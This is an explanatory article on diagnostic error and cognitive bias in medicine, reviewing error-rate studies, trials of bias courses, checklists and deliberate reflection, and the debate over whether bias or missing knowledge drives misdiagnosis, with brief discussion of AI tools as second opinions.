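# Can AI assistance correct biased medical judgement where training has failed?

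## What goes wrong when doctors diagnose, and what part does bias play?

Diagnosis means finding out which disease, if any, explains a patient's complaint. A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, missed, or later than the available information allowed. Some errors happen because a disease looks like something else, some because the hospital loses a result or fails to order a scan in time, and some because the doctor reasons poorly. Much of the writing on poor reasoning concerns cognitive bias, which systematically pulls judgement away from what the evidence supports. Debiasing is any measure meant to reduce the effect of such a bias. It long consisted of courses, checklists and advice to slow down, but can now include an AI system that assesses the same patient and gives its own opinion.

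### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Doctors usually think of a few possible diagnoses almost at once, before they have all the facts, and spend the rest of the consultation testing them with questions, a physical examination, blood tests and scans. Each new finding should make one diagnosis more likely and another less so. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite a study in which emergency physicians formed most of their hypotheses without conscious effort, before assessing the patient or within the first five minutes.

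The usual explanation is dual process theory, which psychologists developed outside medicine. In Type 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, the doctor recognises a diagnosis because the patient resembles earlier patients. In Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate, the doctor weighs the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. Hartigan and colleagues give the example of an obese patient with diabetes and a red, warm, painful leg. A doctor relying on recognition would diagnose a skin infection. A doctor who looked more slowly at the history would find recent surgery and contraceptive pills, and would also consider a blood clot. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, trace most biases to Type 1 thinking and argue that a doctor can correct them only by switching to Type 2. But Type 1 thinking is right most of the time, and Type 2 thinking also produces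 errors. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, researchers listened to students thinking aloud during simulated cases and found only slightly more bias in intuitive reasoning (a rate of 4.2% per statement) than in analytical reasoning (3.0%).

### Four biases and one patient

Hartigan and colleagues count nearly 40 biases described in medicine. Four of them come up repeatedly in work on diagnosis, and one invented patient can illustrate all four.

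A 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department in January. She is short of breath, her chest hurts when she breathes in, and she has a slight fever. The triage nurse writes "chest infection?" on her form. The form does not mention that a surgeon replaced her knee three weeks ago. She has a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled from her leg to her lung and could kill her.

A doctor who has treated four people with pneumonia during a shift may judge it likely in the next patient because it comes easily to mind. This is called availability bias. In a January with many pneumonia cases, a fifth is somewhat more likely than usual, but the bias lies in giving the four earlier patients more weight than they deserve.

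The nurse's note also suggested pneumonia, and the doctor sticks with that diagnosis. The woman's oxygen level is lower than a small pneumonia would explain, but the doctor attributes that to her smoking. The doctor is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer or number encountered, whether one's own or someone else's.

The chest X-ray comes next and shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor stops looking there and never examines her legs, where the left calf is swollen. Stopping after the first finding is called search satisficing, or "satisfaction of search" among radiologists. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2011) describes a radiologist who noted a kidney tumour on an abdominal scan, stopped there, and so did not catch the patient's appendicitis early.

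Finally, the doctor diagnoses pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and sends her home without considering what else could cause the same symptoms. This is premature closure, accepting a diagnosis before checking the alternatives. According to the Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, it is particularly common when a patient seems to be having a recurrence of a known illness. For example, a doctor may assume that a woman with a long history of migraine and a new severe headache is having another migraine, when she is actually bleeding into the space around her brain.

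These categories overlap. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning, puts anchoring and premature closure in a single row of its table of biases. They are still worth distinguishing, because anchoring affects how much weight a doctor gives to later evidence, while premature closure means the doctor stops looking for more. A list of alternative diagnoses is an obvious remedy for premature closure, but it can create a new anchor if its first entry is wrong.

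### How often doctors get it wrong

The most careful recent estimates come from chart review, in which trained clinicians read a patient's records and judge whether somebody missed a chance to make the diagnosis. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues used this method in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* to study general medicine patients at a large teaching hospital in Boston. They sampled 675 of 9,147 eligible stays, taking every patient who moved to intensive care after the first day but only 2.4% of those whose stay was uneventful, and then weighted the results to restore the true proportions. Two reviewers read each case, and a panel of five settled the doubtful ones. The estimated rate of harmful diagnostic error was 7.2% of patients, with a margin of error from 4.7% to 9.8%. Severe harm followed in 1.1% of patients.

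A newer Swiss figure is twice as high. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 347 randomly ordered patients from five hospitals and found at least one error in 52, or 15%. Counting only harmful errors, the figure is about 12%. They suggest that their broader definition explains part of the difference, since they counted a missed opportunity even when nobody established a final diagnosis.

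Rates outside the ward look lower. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of general practitioners reviewed 2,057 consultations in 21 English practices and agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed diagnostic opportunity in 4.3%. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, cites about 5% for American outpatients, or 12 million errors a year. For emergency departments, *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) gives 5.2%. That number deserves less trust than the others because, according to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, the American national estimate for emergency care is extrapolated from four small studies, all done in other countries.

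All of these figures are probably too low, because reviewers can only find what somebody wrote down. Newman-Toker describes two academic hospitals where researchers followed emergency patients forward in time, with telephone calls, and found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as chart review had found there. Averages also obscure large differences between diseases. Emergency departments miss strokes about 11 times as often as heart attacks, for which there are good blood tests and strict protocols.

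The best-known estimate of harm is that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because of a missed or late diagnosis. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, took 15 dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. They multiplied the number of new cases of each by the share that doctors miss and the share of those missed cases that lead to serious harm, then scaled the total up to cover all other diseases. The harm rate is the least reliable part of the calculation. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, note that it rests on five studies, two of which asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to recall errors that did serious harm. They also object to treating a missed secondary diagnosis as equally dangerous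 as a missed main one. Counting only main diagnoses, they estimate about half a million.

### How much of the error is bias?

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), the standard citation, examined 100 errors drawn from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, using records and, where possible, interviews with the clinicians to look for causes. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, to 65%; many cases had both. Premature closure was the most common cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Marx and colleagues found something similar two decades later. In 40 of their 52 patients, the doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis or considered it late, and in 26 they gave too much weight to a competing one.

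Data support the claim that faulty thinking contributes to most diagnostic errors, but they come from reviews of cases already known to have gone wrong. A reviewer who knows that a woman with a swollen calf had a clot will see the swelling as an obvious clue. Marx and colleagues list this hindsight bias first among their study's limitations. Reviewers must also infer the doctor's thinking from a chart. Croskerry and colleagues present two real cases as examples of biased reasoning, but concede that the descriptions cannot establish which kind of thinking the doctor was using. Asking the doctor afterwards is of limited help, since clinicians are not fully aware of their own reasoning steps, as *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* notes.

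Doctors routinely settle on the first plausible diagnosis and are mostly right. A study that collects only the misdiagnoses has nothing to compare them with, so it cannot show how much riskier it is to stop there than to keep considering other diagnoses. Recording that a doctor "failed to consider the correct diagnosis" also comes close to restating that an error happened. That description would equally fit a doctor who had never learned about the disease, which is one reason researchers still argue over whether bias or missing knowledge causes the errors.

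ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, gives a much smaller figure. It attributes fewer than 3% of the diagnostic errors it analysed to a doctor who had all the facts and still reached the wrong hypothesis. That excludes search satisficing, as in the case of the woman with the clot, whose doctor never looked at her calf and so didn't have all the facts. The 3% and the 74% therefore measure different things.

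Experiments are a better guide to whether bias can cause errors, because the researcher fixes the case in advance. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians, and every study found some bias or personality trait at work. Where the studies measured diagnosis, biases were associated with inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of cases. However, Saposnik and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality. In the three most comprehensive studies, the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%, so wide a range that they can hardly have been measuring the same thing. Bias can lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis, but its share of the errors on an ordinary ward is unknown.

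### Second opinions from people and machines

A second opinion is an appealing remedy for bias because the second doctor has not spent the evening treating pneumonia and has no first guess to defend. UCSF recommends it against premature closure, availability bias and confirmation bias (looking only for evidence that supports one's theory). It does not help when the second doctor merely adopts the first one's conclusion. Merck Manuals describes consultants who do this, and electronic records that repeat a tentative diagnosis from note to note until everyone takes it for a fact.

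Two rather different kinds of AI can assist with diagnosis. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. The doctor types in the case, gets back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons, and can then ask follow-up questions. The model works only from what the doctor chose to type, so if the doctor leaves out the knee operation and the calf, it lacks the best clues to the clot. An image-reading AI takes in the X-ray, scan or photograph directly and typically marks a suspicious area or gives a score for how likely a given disease is. The doctor's summary cannot mislead it, but it usually covers a fixed set of findings and has no information beyond the picture.

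Either kind can be wrong. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, and so repeating its errors. If a program had labelled the woman's X-ray "pneumonia", her doctor might have felt even more certain. The opposite failure is underuse of advice, which means keeping one's own wrong answer when the machine's advice is correct. To benefit from the machine, a doctor has to accept its good advice and reject its bad advice without knowing beforehand which is which.

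### How researchers test a remedy

Most experiments in this field use vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. In a typical AI trial, researchers prepare a few cases with known answers. They randomly assign doctors to work through the cases with either the AI or their usual reference sources, then compare the two groups.

The simplest way to score the answers is to count correct final diagnoses. Some trials instead use a diagnostic reasoning score. Each doctor writes down the most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders, who don't know which group the doctor was in, mark every part against a fixed key. If a doctor answers "pneumonia" in the case of the woman with the clot, but lists pulmonary embolism second, cites the swollen calf and orders the right scan, the doctor loses the marks for the final diagnosis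 but earns many of the others. This seems fair, since the scan would probably save her. It also means that a group's average score can rise without any change in its number of correct diagnoses.

Vignettes let researchers give a hundred doctors the same case and plant a misleading triage note or false AI advice, which would be indefensible with a real patient. But whoever wrote the vignette has already done much of the diagnosing. If the text describes the patient's calf, for example, the doctors don't have to think of looking at it. They also work without interruptions, and their wrong answers hurt no one.

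Measuring what happens to patients means following them for weeks to see whether the diagnosis proved correct and whether they returned, deteriorated or died. Even then, judging whether there was an error is partly a matter of opinion. The two Swiss reviewers, working separately, both saw an error in only 18 patients, and most of the others were counted after discussion. Because errors are uncommon, a trial would also need roughly 3,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one quarter in a 7% error rate. Of the 20 studies that Saposnik and colleagues reviewed, 14 used written vignettes and two looked at patient outcomes.

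## Does teaching clinicians about bias reduce diagnostic error?

Researchers have tried three remedies for biased diagnosis, and reviews often pool them. Courses teach clinicians about biases in the hope that they will remember them weeks later when seeing a patient. Checklists and prompts remind clinicians during the case. Deliberate reflection is a fixed procedure in which the clinician lists the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis before deciding. Pooling the results hides an important difference, because a doctor who once took a course must notice unaided that something may be wrong, while a doctor using a checklist doesn't have to. Courses have the weakest record and reflection the best, but nobody has shown that any of the three lowers the rate of misdiagnosis in real patients.

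### What a bias course contains

Most courses draw on the idea of cognitive forcing strategies, which Croskerry set out in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule or prompt that makes the clinician stop and check for a bias or an alternative. Some are universal, and others apply only in a narrow situation, such as Hartigan and colleagues' example of looking for a second fracture after finding one on a hand X-ray. Croskerry argued that teaching these strategies to students and practising doctors could "inoculate" them against diagnostic errors.

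For a lesson on bias to prevent an error, as Hartigan and colleagues describe it, the doctor must know the common biases, notice when one is affecting their judgement, decide to intervene and apply the right strategy, all without becoming paralysed by doubt. A course can supply the knowledge fairly easily, but the doctor has to do the rest later, on a busy shift, with no teacher present.

Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes a 30-minute course for first-year residents (doctors in specialist training). They learn about fast and slow thinking, match 14 short cases of error to the biases behind them, discuss in pairs which situations are risky, and choose one debiasing strategy to use at work. Before the lecture, 5 of the 14 residents rated their knowledge of cognitive biases as good or extensive, and afterwards 12 did. All 14 said they were likely to change their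 practice. Ginsburg did not test whether the residents' diagnoses became more accurate, which is a common omission. Hartigan and colleagues describe a much longer curriculum that made internal medicine residents better at recognising biases, but its developers did not look at errors in patients either.

### A seminar for medical students

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues measured diagnoses in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014). Their trial followed 191 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada through a four-week emergency medicine placement. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing (stopping after the first finding) and availability bias. An instructor explained how to notice and counter each bias in their own thinking. The students then practised on cases and received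 feedback, and the instructor also told them that the same biases would occur in other settings. The other 46 students were controls and had the 90 minutes for private study.

More than three weeks later, everyone took a computer exam of 48 questions, six of which were test cases. Two of the six had two correct diagnoses, such as a hand X-ray showing a broken bone in the palm and a dislocated fingertip. Two "false-positive" cases had only one correct diagnosis, to catch students who had just learned to always add a second. The last two involved an uncommon disease that resembled a common one, such as a lung abscess resembling pneumonia.

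| What the student did | Trained | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Gave the uncommon, correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The students were also at least as ready to report a second diagnosis that did not exist as to look for one that did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their main problem was stopping the search too soon.

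Still, this is weaker evidence of failure than the title suggests. Sherbino and colleagues did not randomise the students. They gave the seminar to the first eight groups and used the next three as controls, until a change to the curriculum cut recruitment short. With only 46 controls, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. It would probably have missed a real improvement of five or ten points, which would have been worthwhile for a 90-minute seminar. In the false-positive cases, the trained students named the one real diagnosis more often, 77% against 55%. The seminar may have helped them, or they may have been stronger students, since the two groups came from different years of the medical school.

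Forgetting over the three-week gap probably doesn't explain the result. The same group had also found no effect in a smaller pilot that tested students straight after the teaching.

### Courses with better results

The most impressive result for a course comes from psychiatry. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection*, Jenkins and Youngstrom recruited 137 American mental health professionals averaging about nine years of experience. All watched a short online presentation about bipolar disorder in children, a condition that clinicians both miss and overdiagnose, and 56 also received a debiasing course. Everyone then diagnosed the same four written cases. Those who had taken the course made 1.5 errors on average, and the others made 3.0.

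The gains varied with the case. One vignette described a depressed 14-year-old girl, and clinicians were supposed to ask whether she had ever had periods of mania, the abnormally high mood that marks bipolar disorder. In the trained group 23% made an error, against 69% of the controls. For a seven-year-old boy with both mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the error rates were 29% with training and 59% without. Training helped less with an 11-year-old girl who had textbook mania, where 61% of the trained clinicians made an error, against 82% of the controls.

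This was a randomised trial with working clinicians, and halving the errors is a big effect, but it is hard to say what caused it. The course covered biases, but it also gave clinicians symptom checklists, a mnemonic for the signs of bipolar disorder, and a method for calculating the probability of the disorder from its frequency in the clinic, the family history and a test score. In one of the four cases, clinicians had to estimate that probability, and an answer counted as correct only if it fell within five points of the calculated 27%. The controls guessed 46% on average and the trained group 34%. The controls had not been taught the method, so they could hardly have answered correctly except by luck.

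Jenkins and Youngstrom therefore tested a bundle, much of which was knowledge about one disease. Learning about bias may have made the clinicians more willing to use the tools, but the trial can't show whether it did, because it had no third group that received the tools without the lessons on bias. The clinicians also took the test immediately after the course, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

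*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a guide from early 2026 that still recommends teaching about bias, cites another favourable result. In a study by Chew and colleagues, final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better than controls on five cases designed to provoke those biases. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that students were not randomly assigned to receive the teaching.

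Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, collected 17 studies of courses, strategies and tools. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement and four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. Most of the positive results came from studies they rated as good. Five of the seven studies with that rating reported better accuracy, compared with one of the four rated as poor. This count ignores how large each study was and how much it improved accuracy, but it suggests that debiasing has sometimes worked.

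### Checklists and prompts during the case

With a checklist, clinicians don't have to remember what the course taught them. AHRQ distinguishes content checklists, which list medical steps such as calculating the heart rate when reading an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), from process checklists, which list questions about the clinician's thinking, such as "what else can it be?" Strictly speaking, only process checklists are a form of debiasing. Several studies found that content checklists reduced errors in reading ECGs. Elsewhere, their effects have often been small or have appeared only in some clinicians.

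The best-known process list is probably SLOW, which O'Sullivan and Schofield designed and tested in a randomised trial (*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, 2019). Its four letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what is lacking or what links the findings, consider the opposite, and think of the worst case. Volunteers, from medical students to senior doctors, worked through ten online cases, each built to trigger a particular bias. Half had to complete the SLOW checklist after each case before moving on.

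The group using the SLOW checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, and the control group got 3.1. The cases were hard, and on one of them only one participant gave the correct answer. The checklist also did little to slow participants down. Those using it took about 25 minutes in total and the controls about 23, a difference well within chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts.

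Doctors liked the tool, though. In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors solved the cases aloud, most of them with the tool, and O'Sullivan and Schofield judged that it made the participants' thinking more careful and their plans for the patient safer. Users' enthusiasm for a debiasing tool is evidently a poor guide to whether it improves their answers, so the 14 residents' plans to change their practice may not mean that their diagnoses improved.

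About 300 volunteers began the trial, but most answered a question or two and left. Only 76 gave usable responses, and O'Sullivan and Schofield had planned for 168. The study was therefore underpowered, but it still provides some evidence about the effect they had assumed, which was that SLOW would add one correct answer in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.94 of a case worse to 0.45 of a case better. A gain of one case in ten therefore looks unlikely, at least among people who finished, but a gain of a third of a case remains quite possible.

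Prompting people to think of alternative diagnoses does little to help if they can't think of the right one. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested this in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* by showing 90 medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath and letting them order any tests they wanted. There was no real difference in accuracy between students who had to write down and rank all the diagnoses they were considering, who got 53% of cases right, and students who received no help, who got 49% right.

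Other students got the same instruction plus a printed list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. The researchers left the correct diagnosis off the list for half of the cases and warned the students that this could happen. Accuracy rose to 75% when the list included the correct diagnosis but was 43% when it didn't, slightly below that of the students who had no list, though that drop could be due to chance. The students also spent longest on the cases where the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, averaging 4 minutes 20 seconds, compared with just under 3 minutes without a list.

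So the effect came mostly from the suggestion itself, and the instruction to reconsider added very little. An AI system's list is also a set of suggestions, though tailored to the patient, and it too can omit the correct diagnosis.

### Deliberate reflection

Reflection takes more effort than a course or a checklist. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor first reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected with that disease but are absent. Finally, the doctor thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

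For the woman with a clot in her lung whose doctor diagnosed pneumonia, the doctor would list her fever and the shadow on the X-ray as evidence for pneumonia, and her unexpectedly low oxygen as evidence against it. If the doctor then considers pulmonary embolism and lists the findings it should produce, a swollen leg would be among them, and the doctor may finally examine her calf. But reflection can't bring embolism to mind, so this only works if the doctor has already thought of it.

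Two reviews found more support for guided reflection than for other interventions. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, sorted 28 studies by type and found guided reflection the most consistently successful, across five studies. They also found improvements with cognitive forcing strategies. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, gathered 44 studies with 4,380 participants and calculated an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They could not calculate an average effect for bias workshops, checklists or any other intervention, because the methods of those studies were too weak or too different to combine.

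Whether reflection helps seems to depend on experience. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which conscious deliberation improved residents' accuracy on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In another of Mamede's experiments, reflection counteracted availability bias in residents. Hartigan and colleagues suspect that reflection requires a base of medical knowledge, and add that the residents may have benefited simply from having more time with the case. Most of this research involves doctors early in their careers, so it is unclear how much reflection would help a consultant with 20 years of experience.

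### How large is the average effect?

Two newer meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials into one estimate, report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a value of about 0.2 small.

Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 studies of tools that clinicians could use at work. Results varied widely between studies, but much of the variation disappeared when Staal and colleagues removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand. The remaining studies gave a g of 0.20 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). This is decent evidence that the tools help a little, but almost no evidence about courses, because the estimate excludes the studies that included training.

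The nearest equivalent for teaching is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025). It covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, and the 41 trials that could be combined gave an effect size of g = 0.26 (interval 0.14 to 0.39). But the trials involved students in general and mostly measured whether they committed a bias on a set task, which is quite different from diagnosing a patient. Swaryandini and colleagues rated all the trials as having an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and saw signs that some unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, so the true effect could easily be smaller.

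On O'Sullivan and Schofield's ten-case test, a g of 0.20 equals about three extra correct diagnoses in every hundred cases. Their reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 correct answers, and 0.20 of that is 0.3 of a case in ten. A group like their controls, who got 31 in a hundred right, would get 34. By the same conversion, Staal and colleagues' interval is a gain of between 1.5 and 4.4 per hundred, and the higher figure for guided reflection is a gain of almost six.

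The conversion assumes that scores on other tests vary about as much as they did on this one. If the standard deviation were 2.5 answers instead of 1.5, the same g would mean five extra diagnoses per hundred. The conversion also assumes cases as hard as these, where doctors are wrong most of the time. On an ordinary ward most diagnoses are already correct, so the gain would presumably be smaller.

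An improvement of three in a hundred would be well worth having if it were real and the training took only a few minutes. But the individual trials were much too small to detect it. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.20. O'Sullivan and Schofield ended up with 37 in each, and Sherbino and colleagues had 46 controls, so their null results don't contradict the meta-analyses. Jenkins and Youngstrom's result is harder to reconcile with the meta-analyses. Their course's effect on the number of errors was 1.67 standard deviations, about eight times Staal and colleagues' average, which is another reason to think the course taught more than an awareness of bias.

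### Training outside medicine

Some of the best evidence for bias training comes from studies of people who aren't clinicians. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which a single training session had medium to large effects. One version of the training is a detective game, which gives much more practice than a lecture. The player searches for a missing neighbour, makes decisions that are prone to bias, and after each level receives personal feedback on how biased those decisions were.

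The usual objection is that people who do well on such tests know they are being tested for bias. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) avoided this problem by offering the game to business students in Paris and testing them separately, in an ordinary class with no mention of the game. The students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The engine failures alone showed no clear link with temperature, but including the races without failures showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Some students happened to play the game before the class, and others were due to play it afterwards.

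Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, the wrong answer, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played. The accepted manuscript describes this as a 29% reduction, but the raw figures give 19%, as does the abstract of the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Students who had played more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days.

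This is evidence that training can carry over to a new problem without a reminder. Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) acknowledge in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*, an article for a general audience, that most of the evidence since the 1970s had suggested it does not.

The students, however, chose their own training dates, so the more diligent ones may have trained early, and the trained group did score higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and also compared students who played the game in the few days before the class with those who played in the few days after, and the effect remained. But the study tested a single decision in a classroom, and most of the trained students still got it wrong. The game also taught a general habit of looking for evidence against one's own theory, in a case where all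 the evidence was on the page. A doctor looking for evidence against pneumonia also needs the medical knowledge to recognise it.

### Errors in real patients

Almost nothing is known about whether any of this affects patient care. None of the 17 studies that Tung and Melchiorre reviewed examined diagnostic decisions in a clinical setting, and none followed participants long term. Of the 1,530 participants, 30 were fully trained attending physicians. This had hardly changed by late 2025. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, researchers still study doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a proposal for encouraging slower reasoning in hospitals, also notes the lack of real-world data.

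Hartigan and colleagues describe two studies that come closer to answering this question. In one, family medicine residents attended a workshop on bias, and trained teachers then helped them apply it to clinic patients with new problems. Even with this help, the residents became no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias, though the study did not count misdiagnoses. In the other, hospital doctors used a guided reflection tool to review patients who had been readmitted, and readmissions within 30 days then fell and stayed lower. But these doctors changed how they planned discharges, so the improvement may have been unrelated to diagnosis.

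Vignette studies probably overstate how well the remedies work. AHRQ points out that participants have to use the checklist on every case, while doctors at work may use it inconsistently. It also notes that experimenters tend to pick complex cases, which are not typical of a doctor's day. Checklists may also do harm in practice, for instance by prompting needless tests, and most studies haven't looked for such harm.

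Bias training has not lived up to the promise of inoculation. More than 20 years after Croskerry's proposal, the evidence that a short course on biases makes doctors diagnose better is thin and mixed, and the course with the clearest success also taught a great deal about the disease being diagnosed. But the data don't show that such courses are ineffective. The null trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the meta-analyses suggest that tools and reflection do help modestly, at least on written cases. None of these reviews describes a trial large enough to find out whether a course prevents errors on a ward.

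## Why does knowing about a bias not prevent it?

Courses on bias are based on the assumption that doctors usually know enough to reach the right diagnosis, and go wrong because a bias stops them from using what they know. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, is the best-known defender of that view. Geoff Norman, an emeritus professor at McMaster University who has spent decades studying how doctors reason, thinks they mostly go wrong because they lack the relevant knowledge or can't retrieve it when they need it. If Norman is right, it is no surprise that courses on bias do so little, because they don't address either problem.

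### What the two sides predict

In Croskerry's account, fast Type 1 thinking proposes a diagnosis, and slow Type 2 thinking should check it but often doesn't. Monteiro, in *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy*, calls this a default-interventionist model because fast thinking runs by default and slow thinking intervenes afterwards. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, attribute cognitive failure mainly to judgement and reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Much current teaching reflects the same view. Ginsburg's introduction to the 30-minute course for residents attributes medical errors largely to cognition rather than lack of knowledge, and *Clarifying the muddle*, a taxonomy of medical biases, notes that many position papers and guidelines treat bias as a primary cause of error.

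Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, reply that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking, and come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge". This knowledge includes experience as well as textbook facts. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, put most weight on experiential knowledge, the memory of many earlier patients. A doctor seeing the woman with a clot in her lung may think of a clot at once if they have seen several that came with a slight fever. If they have only read that clots cause breathlessness, they may never think of it, however carefully they go over the case.

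If Croskerry is right, doctors should make fewer mistakes when they have more time or try to be careful, and learning to recognise biases should help them. If Norman is right, extra time should do little for a doctor who doesn't know the disease well, and only teaching about the disease should help. But Croskerry and colleagues also say that a doctor can't override a first impression without having learned the alternatives. Both sides therefore think knowledge is necessary, but they disagree about whether doctors usually have it.

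### Telling doctors to slow down

In the simplest test of whether slowing down helps, researchers give two groups of doctors the same written cases and tell one group to be careful and thorough and the other to go as fast as possible. Three experiments of this kind found no difference in accuracy. Pelaccia and colleagues conclude from this and related work that slowing down does not make doctors more accurate.

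They also describe a study in which residents and senior doctors saw ECGs and chest X-rays for between 0.175 seconds and one second and judged whether each was normal. The doctors were right about 70% to 83% of the time, and longer glimpses helped only a little. In a second study, with times of up to 20 seconds, accuracy hardly changed after the first five. Doctors who looked for longer caught slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. However, judging whether an X-ray looks abnormal is a very different task from working out why a patient is breathless.

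Pelaccia and colleagues also point out that fast diagnoses are more often correct than slow ones. This point carries less weight because easy cases are both quick to diagnose and hard to get wrong, so fast diagnoses would be correct more often even if slowing down helped a great deal on difficult cases.

A second look doesn't seem to help much either. In an experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, residents diagnosed cases as quickly as they could and could then return to any of them. They had spent longer on the cases they got wrong and were more likely to return to them, so they had some sense of which ones they had got wrong. But they changed their answer in only 8% of those cases.

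There are exceptions. Severe time pressure made novices less accurate in one experiment, but the researchers kept telling them that they were falling behind, so anxiety may explain the result. In another, participants did better after hearing that faculty members had found the cases difficult. Deliberate reflection, which is also slow, has the best record of any debiasing method. Croskerry's side can count this as a success for Type 2 thinking, while Norman's side can answer that reflection works by making doctors search their memory for findings that don't fit, which would explain why it seems to depend on experience. On either reading, the benefit comes mainly from how the doctor uses the extra time.

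### Can anyone spot a bias?

Croskerry's remedy also requires doctors to recognise a bias when it occurs. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether doctors can do that under easy conditions. They gave 37 physicians a list of biases and eight written accounts of a colleague working through a case, and asked which biases were present. The physicians were well qualified, since they came from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members take a special interest in diagnostic error.

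The physicians did not agree on which biases were present. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. Their answers did change with the outcome of the case. They named 1.75 biases on average in the half of cases where the outcome implied a correct diagnosis, and 3.45 where it implied a wrong one.

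This is hindsight bias, and it is a serious problem for teaching people to catch bias in themselves, because the outcome drove much of the labelling and a doctor with a patient doesn't know the outcome yet. Being more suspicious wouldn't help much either. The physicians in the study found nearly two biases per case even when the diagnosis was apparently right, so a doctor who stopped at every sign of bias would stop constantly, mostly for correct diagnoses.

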